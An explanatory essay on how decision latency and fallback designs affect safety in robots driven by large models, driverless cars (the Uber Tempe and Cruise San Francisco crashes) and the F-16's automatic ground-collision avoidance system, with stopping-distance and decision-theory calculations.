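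The gain from 72.5 to 80 per cent is only three matches and may be chance, but the collapse at 178 milliseconds is not. Making the model faster than the game's limit reduced its accuracy and brought no benefit. In a simulation of share trading, a larger and slower model did best, earning 26.5 per cent in a day at 713 milliseconds per decision. A model half its size took 386 milliseconds and lost 7.3 per cent.

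The agents in RT-Safe are far from such a limit. Their moves take half a second to two seconds, and at default settings even the fastest model spends about five seconds reasoning before each one.

### How long GPT-6 Astra takes to control a robot

Astra can do well on robot tasks when the world pauses while the model computes. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra controlled a simulated arm in 800 tasks that required remembering earlier events. It succeeded in 92.1 per cent of them, compared with 60.8 per cent for the best trained policy on the benchmark's leaderboard. It averaged 9.5 calls per task. Grid Robotics puts the time per call at 18.3 seconds, which adds up to almost three minutes of computing per task.

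Controlling a walking robot takes far longer. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), a 30-second run took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, so the physics simulation had to pause for about 2.8 hours in total. In *RoboICL* (2026), Astra moved objects with a robot arm, taking about 52 seconds per call to align blocks and 36 to pick things up.

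These figures come from different tasks, settings and connections, so they don't show how much harder one task is than another. They are all much longer than the 7.7 seconds Astra took on RT-Safe's hard routes, where it only had to pick one of 16 actions.

A real arm can often wait, but the task then takes a long time. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that repeated attempts and corrections can stretch a real-world task to about 20 minutes. Grid Robotics cites another test on a real arm in which frontier models took about 30 minutes for tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds.

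### Better decisions within a fixed deadline

Frontier models have often become more capable by reasoning for longer. Grid Robotics argues that robots need what it calls capped scaling, in which models make better decisions within a fixed deadline. People begin to tighten their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip, and they deliberate only about what can wait. A robot's main model could similarly leave fast reactions to simpler controllers and reason briefly, in terms of points, regions and short plans.

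Grid Robotics illustrates this proposal with schematic curves instead of measurements. It is not yet known whether brief reasoning would be as accurate on physical tasks. One result from a simulated benchmark supports the idea, since more reasoning raised Astra's success rate only from 72.7 to 74.5 per cent but multiplied the delay by 2.6. However, cutting reasoning too much may be unsafe, because Sonnet's collisions while acting nearly tripled at the lowest setting in RT-Safe.

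Xu and colleagues tried to improve the decisions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, while keeping its decision latency fixed at three seconds. To generate training data, they wrote an expert program that could read the exact positions and speeds of pedestrians from the simulator. One version of the model learned to imitate the expert from camera images and text. Other versions used offline reinforcement learning, which estimates from recorded runs how much reward each action leads to. The reward favoured progress and penalized collisions, traffic violations and time. The last version also learned from 120 runs by an earlier version, including failed ones.

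| Version | Reached the destination | Collisions per run | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 25.0% | 9.16 | 17.8 |
| Imitation | 87.5% | 5.28 | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, expert's runs | 78.1% | 2.81 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, expert's and own runs | 87.5% | 1.59 | 2.0 |

With the same three-second delay, the model trained on both kinds of runs had about a ninth of the untrained model's collision rate and less than a third of the imitator's. It also progressed 2.94 metres per decision, compared with 0.62 without training, so it needed fewer decisions to cover the same distance.

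The test covered only 32 runs on easy routes, although both maps were new to the model. The best version still collided with a vehicle in 4 of the 32 runs, as many as the imitator, so the irreversible errors remained largely unsolved. Waiting wasn't a reliable fallback. A variant of the imitator that always took its top-rated action reached the destination in only 34.4 per cent of runs, partly because it rated waiting at crossings slightly higher than moving and sometimes never left.

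### A slow model beside a fast navigator

A robot can also call its slow model less often. In one task from *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), Astra needed 17 calls when it ordered one movement at a time, but only 6 when it wrote short programs that carried out several movements. Like Inkling's long moves, this reduces thinking time, but the robot then acts for longer before the model looks again.

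Another option is to let a fast policy control the robot and call the slow model only in difficult moments, much as the learned gate in the games controlled when the agent planned. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 moves the arm and a detector on the robot's side triggers calls to Astra. On three sets of simulated tasks, the system succeeded almost every time while using about 5,000 tokens (word fragments the model reads or writes) per attempt. A fourth set took about 48,000 per attempt, so token use depends heavily on how often the policy runs into difficulty.

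The fast policy can also serve as a fallback. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a 2026 competition in simulated household tasks. The entrants gave Astra control of 14 tasks, and a learned policy took over for the rest of an attempt if three answers in a row exceeded the time limit. Astra's average score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy alone. The entrants had picked tasks on which the learned policy was weak. The simulation also paused while Astra computed its answers, so the scores don't show how the pair would perform in real time.

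In navigation, the fast component has to keep working while the slow model runs. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a learned planner proposes paths and scores them continuously. A vision-language model takes one to two seconds to evaluate the same paths, and the software combines its delayed evaluation with the planner's latest scores. In scenes that were hard to interpret, the paths chosen by the vision-language model were on average 30 per cent closer to the reference path than the planner's choices. In routine scenes, the planner was often just as good. On a real robot, the combination needed substantially fewer human interventions than either the planner alone or a simple version in which the robot followed the slow model directly.

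Xu and colleagues mention two other systems built on this idea. AsyncVLA pairs a large model, whose answers may be delayed by computing and communication, with a controller on the robot that keeps reacting. TIC-VLA combines slow reasoning with responsive navigation among moving people and objects.

None of RT-Safe's eight models was paired with a fast planner, so nobody knows how many of their collisions one would have prevented. The slow model in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* was also several times faster than most of RT-Safe's models. It can only choose among the planner's proposals, so even a correct judgement doesn't help if none of them is safe.

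## Two driverless-car crashes

Even the worst collision in RT-Safe only ends a simulated run, but driverless cars have made similar mistakes around real people, and investigators have documented two of the crashes in unusual detail. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman more than five seconds before it hit and killed her, but it never correctly identified her or predicted her path. The car waited for more certainty when it had no time left. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then drove on with her underneath. It acted on a wrong conclusion even though it was standing still and had as much time as it needed to check.

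The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Tempe crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline based on the car's recordings. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultants Exponent to report on the San Francisco crash. Cruise (2024) made both reports public, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

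### From detection to impact in Tempe

Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 72 kilometres an hour at night when a 49-year-old woman pushed her bicycle across the road, well away from any crosswalk.

The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For instance, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software treated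 it as new and stopped using its earlier positions.

| Time before impact | Speed | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Other | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | None |
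| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |
| 0 s | 63 km/h | – | – | Hits her |

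The car slowed slightly before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

A few successive positions would have shown that the woman was moving sideways across the road, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. Keeping them might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same class long enough to use some tracking history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even for pedestrians, its list of possible goals did not include crossing a road away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict such a crossing if it tracked the person consistently.

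### When it became too late to brake

The police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared. It also let braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the limit took 1.4 seconds. The table applies the stopping-distance formula from the first section to the recorded speeds, assuming the brakes respond without delay. The last row also accounts for the gradual build-up.

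| Braking | Distance needed to stop | Last moment to start, before impact |
|---|---|---|
| The most the car could do | 20 m | 1.1 s |
| The software's maximum, reached at once | 27 m | 1.5 s |
| The software's maximum, built up gradually | 42 m | 2.2 s |

Two seconds before impact, the software still expected her to continue along the next lane. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. At that point, it was physically possible to stop in time only if the car began braking within a tenth of a second. To stop within its own limits, the car would have had to begin braking a full second earlier.

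The NTSB says an attentive operator would have had to brake by about 2 seconds before impact, apparently because the car would take 2.1 seconds to stop. But a car that brakes steadily covers only half as much ground in that time as one that keeps its speed, so the operator could have braked as late as 1.1 seconds before impact. This correction strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash.

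When the software recognised the emergency, it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the software would apply maximum braking only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

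These rules made hard braking very unlikely. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which braking within its limits could no longer prevent a collision. After the one-second delay the car would be even closer, so braking within the same limits still couldn't prevent the collision unless the other person had moved or another path had opened up. The car could brake hard after the delay only in those cases.

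If the software had started braking without the one-second delay but kept its limits on braking, the car would still have hit the woman at 50 to 56 kilometres an hour, instead of 63, because the braking had to build up so slowly. If the braking had built up four times as fast, as Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been about 35, and the impact would have had less than a third of the energy it had at 63. Braking still helps when it is too late to stop, because a slower impact does less damage and the person has more time to get clear.

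### False alarms and missed hazards

A car that brakes for every doubtful object will often stop for nothing, while one that waits for certainty will sometimes hit a person. Decision theory gives a simple rule for choosing between them. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. The car should brake when

p × (cost of hitting it) > (1 − p) × (cost of braking for nothing)

Suppose that hitting someone is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop. The car should then brake whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Realistically, a death is far worse than that, so the threshold would be even lower.

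At such a threshold, about 99 out of every 100 stops for objects that just exceed it would be unnecessary. Those stops also carry a risk, since a following driver may not react in time. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking, but they gave Uber some reason to worry about unnecessary braking.

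The rule also depends on how much harm braking can still prevent. Uber's software gave no weight to slowing the impact when it couldn't avoid the collision. If braking would halve the harm, the left side of the inequality should count only the half it prevents. In the example, this would raise the threshold from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, which is still very low.

### How long to wait for more evidence

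The rule tells a car what to do if it has to decide now, but often it can wait for another reading. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how long to go on collecting evidence when each new observation has a cost. His method, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running total. For every reading, it adds

ln(P(reading if there is a hazard) / P(reading if there is none))

A reading raises the total if it is more likely when there is a hazard than when there isn't, and lowers it if it is less likely. The car brakes when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β is the accepted chance of missing a real hazard. It dismisses the hazard when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and keeps looking while the total is between the two thresholds. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that if the readings are independent and there is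 no deadline, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

With α = 0.1 per cent and β = 1 per cent, the upper threshold is ln 990, or 6.9. If every reading is twice as likely with a hazard as without one, each adds 0.69, so the car brakes after ten readings. At ten readings per second this takes one second, in which a car at Uber's speed travels 20 metres. If each reading is only 1.2 times as likely with a hazard, the car needs 38 readings and travels 76 metres. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth adds three or four readings in the first case and about 13 in the second. Successive lidar readings of the same confusing object tend to share errors, so in practice they provide less evidence than independent readings.

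Uber's software did not use Wald's test, but the test helps explain why discarding the tracking history was harmful. If the running total of evidence resets to zero every half second, a car that needs ten readings will never reach the threshold.

A fixed threshold also fails when the car runs out of time. Suppose that 1 per cent of objects like the one ahead are hazards, and that the car has made five readings, each twice as likely if the object is a hazard as if it is not. The odds of a hazard have risen from 1 in 99 to 32 in 99, or a probability of 24 per cent. Wald's test with the thresholds above would require five more readings. If the car can still stop after taking them, waiting is sensible, because it may avoid a false alarm. But if the point of no return is now, driving on has an expected loss of 24, while braking has an expected loss of 0.76 (in units of one unnecessary stop). The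 car should require a lot of evidence while it has time, and less as the point of no return approaches, at which point it should use the simple rule from before.

Uber's delay, by contrast, began only when the car was already too close to stop within its braking limits, and it always lasted one second, no matter how strong the evidence was or how little time remained.

A car can also slow down gently before it knows whether an object is a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. This is much less disruptive than an emergency stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, Uber's car was 74 metres from the spot where it hit the woman. If it had started braking then at a mild 2 metres per second squared, it would have reached that spot a second later than it did, travelling at 37 kilometres an hour. She might have been out of its way by then, and if not, the car would have had a much shorter stopping distance once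 it recognised the danger.

### The backups that Uber had removed

The Volvo had its own automatic brake, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and was a reactive layer in the sense used in the first section. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

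Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the braking avoided the collision, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so it may be too favourable. But in tests on a closed course in Britain, the same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

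That left the operator as the fallback. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. The NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

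Uber's design made the operator's job harder. The software gave no alert when it began to suppress braking, and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. According to Exponent, most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and need 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Even an alert when suppression began would therefore have come too late for most people. An operator could serve as a backup only by spotting the danger before the software did.

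People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as its failures become rarer. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. Uber originally put two people in each car, but about five months before the crash it gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

Uber could also have expected someone to cross at that spot. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included dummies that did the same. But the software didn't include crossing away from a crosswalk among the possible goals for pedestrians.

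### A second impact in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan crossed a junction side by side on a green light. A pedestrian had entered the far crosswalk against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 35 kilometres an hour without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Exponent reconstructed what followed.

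| Time from the Cruise car's contact with her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| +0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 s | It stops |
| +1.83 s | It starts moving again |
| +3.8 s | Its traction control reacts as her body resists the movement |
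| +5.8 s | It detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others and begins an immediate stop |
| +8.8 s | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

To avoid hitting her, the car had to brake at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed. The software braked half a second too late. Exponent thinks the first impact may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

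According to Exponent's own figures, there was more time to brake than this suggests. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so software that responded to the first collision had 2.1 seconds to start braking. Even a driver who reacted in 2 seconds, the fastest time in Exponent's range for an unexpected hazard at night, would have braked just in time. Like the NTSB's calculation, Exponent's estimate for drivers adds the full braking time to the reaction time, which makes the last moment to start braking seem earlier than it was.

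The Cruise software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked each path only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path and did not account for what would happen if the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

### Why the car pulled over

After detecting a collision, the software estimated how serious it was and chose one of several fallback actions. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a less serious collision, it would drive to the outermost lane and stop out of the way of traffic.

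The software used the last known position of the object it had been tracking to work out which part of the car had hit the pedestrian. Just before the impact, only one of her legs was visible to the lidar, raised and bent towards the next lane. The software classified the crash as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

The second error was in the car's map, which had the edge of the outermost lane labelled wrongly. The car was already in that lane and had nowhere to go, but because of the wrong label, the software did not treat the car's position as a proper stopping place. A correct estimate of where she was would have led to an emergency stop. Even with the wrong estimate, a correct map would probably have kept the car where it was.

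The software's classification of the pedestrian changed, a problem similar to the one in Tempe. That made no difference to this choice, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. Cruise had not built in the same caution about where the person was after the impact.

Whether pulling over is better than stopping in the lane depends on where the pedestrian is. If she is beside the car, pulling over is a reasonable fallback, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance.

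| Action | Pedestrian beside the car | Pedestrian under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | Clears the lane | Drags her |
| Stay put | Blocks the lane | Avoids further injury from the car's movement |

The rule for braking also applies here. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only if the estimated probability that nobody is underneath is at least 99.9 per cent. The software can't justify that estimate when the car has just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Whether a fallback is safe depends on the situation, although designers often describe the action itself as safe. Here the fallback was safe only under one diagnosis, which the software had not confirmed before acting on it.

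Waiting would also have been much less risky than in Tempe. The Uber car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so with each new reading it was closer to the point where it could no longer avoid the collision. The Cruise car had stopped, and from then on it could make the pedestrian's injuries worse only by driving. It could have collected evidence for a minute or an hour before deciding whether to move, but it paused for less than a tenth of a second.

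It already had some of that evidence. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side from the first contact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but did not classify or track them. The dragging ended because of another wrong diagnosis. The software detected a mismatch in the wheels' rotation and concluded that the car itself had a fault, for which its fallback was to stop at once.

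Cruise also had remote assistance staff in Arizona, who received the first report of any accident and could follow events through the car's cameras. According to a Cruise employee's notes, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the car, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. If the notes are right, the software started moving the car before the staff could step in. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

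### Would faster computers have prevented the crashes?

Neither investigation found that slow computing caused the crash. Uber's car detected the woman 3.4 seconds before its last chance to stop within its own limits, and at times it updated her predicted path within a tenth of a second. A faster processor running the same software would have made the same wrong predictions slightly sooner. In San Francisco, Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The car took almost no time to decide to pull over, so deciding faster would not have changed the outcome.

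Better computing might have helped Uber indirectly. The company added the one-second delay because its software could not reliably tell real hazards from false ones. With more accurate perception, it might have felt able to do without the delay. The Tempe crash therefore involved a speed-accuracy trade-off, but Uber made it in advance. It accepted a second of delay in return for fewer false alarms, and its designers could have chosen differently with the same computer.

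Uber's later changes are good evidence for this. It gradually shortened and then removed the delay, allowed the car to brake hard even when this could only soften an impact, and let the braking build up faster. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's automatic brake could stay on. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself on a crash that it had already studied in detail, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled a different unexpected event.

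Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but its cars were also driving more slowly. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it limited them to 40 kilometres an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 72, and it travels just over half as far while the software computes a response. The lower speed therefore gave Uber's software more time for perception without a faster computer.

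Cruise's own account of the crash was also wrong. About three hours after the crash, its communications staff drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. Cruise still gave the media an incomplete account after that, and it did not mention the dragging in its first meetings with regulators, although it tried to show them the full video. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement but no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators.

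California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars three weeks after the crash, and a safety recall followed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff. Both investigations concern software that is now several years old, so they can't show how often current driverless cars misjudge an uncertain object or move too soon after a crash.

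## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The software in both driverless cars misjudged where a person was or where she was going. The F-16 fighter jet has a safety system that has to work out much less. It keeps checking whether one prepared manoeuvre would still take the aircraft clear of the ground, and carries out that manoeuvre just before it would be too late to work. The pilot can make bad decisions, or none at all, as long as the manoeuvre would still clear the ground.

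Pilots sometimes fly undamaged jets into the ground because they pass out from a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or are concentrating on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

### Why warnings did not help

Engineers first tried to warn the pilot. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16 had six different warning systems before it got automatic collision avoidance, and that they had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react and manoeuvre, so it often sounds when the pilot already has the situation under control. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that pilots learned to ignore the warnings.

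An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. In 2018, a pilot practising for an air show stopped controlling his F-16 after a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity). He was about 1,070 metres above the ground and falling at almost 200 metres per second. The U.S. Air Force calculated that a safe recovery was impossible below 700 metres at that dive angle. The jet fell below that height about two seconds later. The pilot pulled back on the stick three seconds after that, at 124 metres. The timeline of the dive includes no automatic recovery, so it shows only how quickly recovery can become impossible.

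### How much height a recovery takes

A diving aircraft recovers by rolling upright and pulling its nose up. If it pulls with a constant load of n g at a constant speed v, the height it loses is

h = vt sin γ + (v²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

where γ is the dive angle, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time before the pull takes effect. The formula has the same form as the stopping distance in the first section, with one term for the delay and one for the manoeuvre.

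In a 45-degree dive at 283 metres per second (about 1,020 kilometres an hour), the second term is 389 metres for a 7 g pull, 577 metres for 5 g and 760 metres for 4 g. Each second of delay adds 200 metres, slightly more than the difference between a 7 g pull and a 5 g pull.

Real recoveries use more height because the pull takes time to build up. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) on a crash in Michigan gives about 610 metres for a 7 g pull from this dive. The extra 221 metres correspond to about a second of delay.

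### Taking over at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeats the same few steps throughout the flight, as Griffin and colleagues describe them:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright now and then pulled 5 g.
2. It finds the aircraft's position on a stored map of terrain heights and selects the area ahead. The area is normally fan-shaped. It leans into a turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction.
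3. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which reduces the map to a simple profile.
4. If any part of the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot carries out the manoeuvre.

The system compares one path with one profile, so it has very little to compute. It doesn't predict where the pilot is going or determine whether the dive is deliberate.

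An early version from the 1980s measured height with a radar altimeter, which could detect only the ground directly below the aircraft. The stored map, added in 1992, lets the system check terrain several miles away in any direction.

The timing comes from tests in which pilots dived at the ground from many angles. Amy Burns, who managed the programme, told Air Force Magazine that pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. The engineers therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. In the 45-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds is 300 metres of height, and the system's margin is 50 to 160 metres. An attentive pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system largely avoids the false alarms that spoiled the warning systems.

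Pilots can also no longer correct the manoeuvre freely. The test team at first let them override the autopilot at any time, but an override of 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of altitude, according to an account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The team then locked the pilot's roll and yaw controls during a recovery. Pilots can still pull up harder than the autopilot does, and they can switch the system off with a paddle on the stick. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and recovered higher than the automatic 5 g pull would have allowed.

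### Preventing collisions comes third

Three requirements govern the design, and a higher one overrides those below it. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, explains them in detail.

| Priority | Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | Never lose control of the aircraft, exceed its limits or the pilot's, or put either in danger |
| 2 | Do not interfere | Let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation |
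| 3 | Prevent collisions | Pull the aircraft away from the ground |

The system becomes inactive if preventing a collision might cause harm or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. A sudden 5 g pull at the wrong moment can itself cause a crash, and pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

### Tests and rescues

According to Shapiro, the development tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries, none of which failed. If the tests were independent and typical of real emergencies, a failure rate above about 0.18 per cent is unlikely. But real emergencies may differ, because the test pilots were conscious and had chosen their dives. Griffin and colleagues, who helped to develop the system, report that it could have prevented every past F-16 crash of this kind in which the landing gear was up.

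The Air Force began installing the system in 2014. Shapiro describes a rescue in 2016, when a student lost consciousness in a turn and his instructor called three times for him to recover. Fighter Sweep reports that the system took over at 2,670 metres, with the jet flying at 335 metres per second. Two seconds earlier, its nose had been 55 degrees below the horizon. The jet levelled out just below 1,340 metres, after losing about 1,330 metres of altitude. The formula gives a loss of 1,160 metres for a 5 g pull from a 55-degree dive, plus 275 metres for each second of delay, which is close to the actual loss.

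Counts of the rescues vary. A Lockheed Martin spokesperson quoted in Popular Science gave 11 pilots and 10 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These totals probably come from different dates, but people also disagree about which incidents count as rescues. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center credited the software with saving the aircraft in three incidents, while Lockheed Martin accepted only one of them. Nobody can be sure that a pilot would have crashed without the system, although the evidence is strong when the pilot was unconscious.

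The Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16, and all three counts of pilots saved already exceed that. Mechanics were still maintaining the system in March 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

### Aircraft and situations it does not cover

The pilot in the Michigan crash had more than 1,000 hours in the F-16. In December 2020, he became disoriented at night in cloud and entered the 45-degree dive used in the example above. He pulled at most an estimated 4 g. Recovering at 4 g would have taken 1,070 to 1,220 metres of height even if the dive had stayed at 45 degrees, but the dive steepened to almost vertical and he died in the crash.

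The pilot's jet had no Auto GCAS, only an older warning function that used a radar altimeter on the aircraft's belly. At the extreme angle of his dive, the altimeter couldn't measure the distance to the ground, so the warning could not sound.

Auto GCAS might not have saved him either. His satellite navigation had found no satellites, and he had been trying to realign his other navigation system in flight. Auto GCAS needs a precise position to use its map, and it monitors its own components to determine whether a recovery is safe. With such poor navigation data, it might have stayed inactive. The accident report does not discuss this possibility.

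Older F-16s lacked the system because their flight-control computers were analogue and had no software to change. Griffin and colleagues counted about 1,400 such aircraft worldwide and designed extra digital processors for them. The F-22 uses the same recovery manoeuvre but starts it at a preset altitude without scanning the terrain. This works over water or flat ground, but a preset altitude can be too low for a fast, steep dive and needlessly high for a shallow one.

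### Recoverable states

The same idea works for any agent with a tested fallback action. Let R be the set of states from which the agent knows a fallback that avoids lasting harm and ends somewhere it can safely stay. The planner may choose any action, however badly reasoned, as long as the next state is also in R. If it proposes an action that leads out of R, or proposes nothing in time, the agent carries out the fallback.

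If the agent starts in R, this rule keeps it there, because every approved action and every step of the fallback leads to another state in R. If its model of the world is right, the agent will avoid the harm that R was defined to exclude, however slow or unintelligent the planner is and however many errors its plans contain.

For a vehicle that approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at a, a state is in R if

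v² ≤ 2ax

where x is the distance to the wall. Suppose that v is 10 metres per second, a is 5 metres per second squared, and the vehicle makes a decision every 0.2 seconds. At 12 metres from the wall it may hold its speed, because it will still have the 10 metres it needs to brake. At the next decision, holding its speed would leave only 8 metres, so it has to brake. If the vehicle needs additional time to start braking, the check has to use the state it will be in by then.

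The roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama call a state an inevitable collision state if every possible action from it leads to a collision. Avoiding these states is the least restrictive condition that still prevents collisions, but an agent would have to consider every possible manoeuvre to recognise them all. R is easier to check because it needs only one manoeuvre that works.

Some states lie outside both sets. For example, an F-16 flying towards a ridge may be too close to pull up over it but still able to turn away. Auto GCAS tests only the pull-up, so it would take over before the last possible moment. The agent gives up some freedom because it doesn't search for every escape.

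### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, proposed a similar arrangement for software, called the Simplex architecture. It combines a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. A decision module lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still recover from the system's current state. Otherwise it switches to the simple controller.

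In the F-16, the pilot acts as the complex controller, the autopilot that rolls the aircraft and pulls up is the simple controller, and the comparison of the predicted path with the terrain is the decision module. Griffin and colleagues explain that the autopilot has to run on redundant hardware and meet the strictest safety standards. The map and the prediction can run on ordinary avionics because monitors in the flight-control system check that they are working properly.

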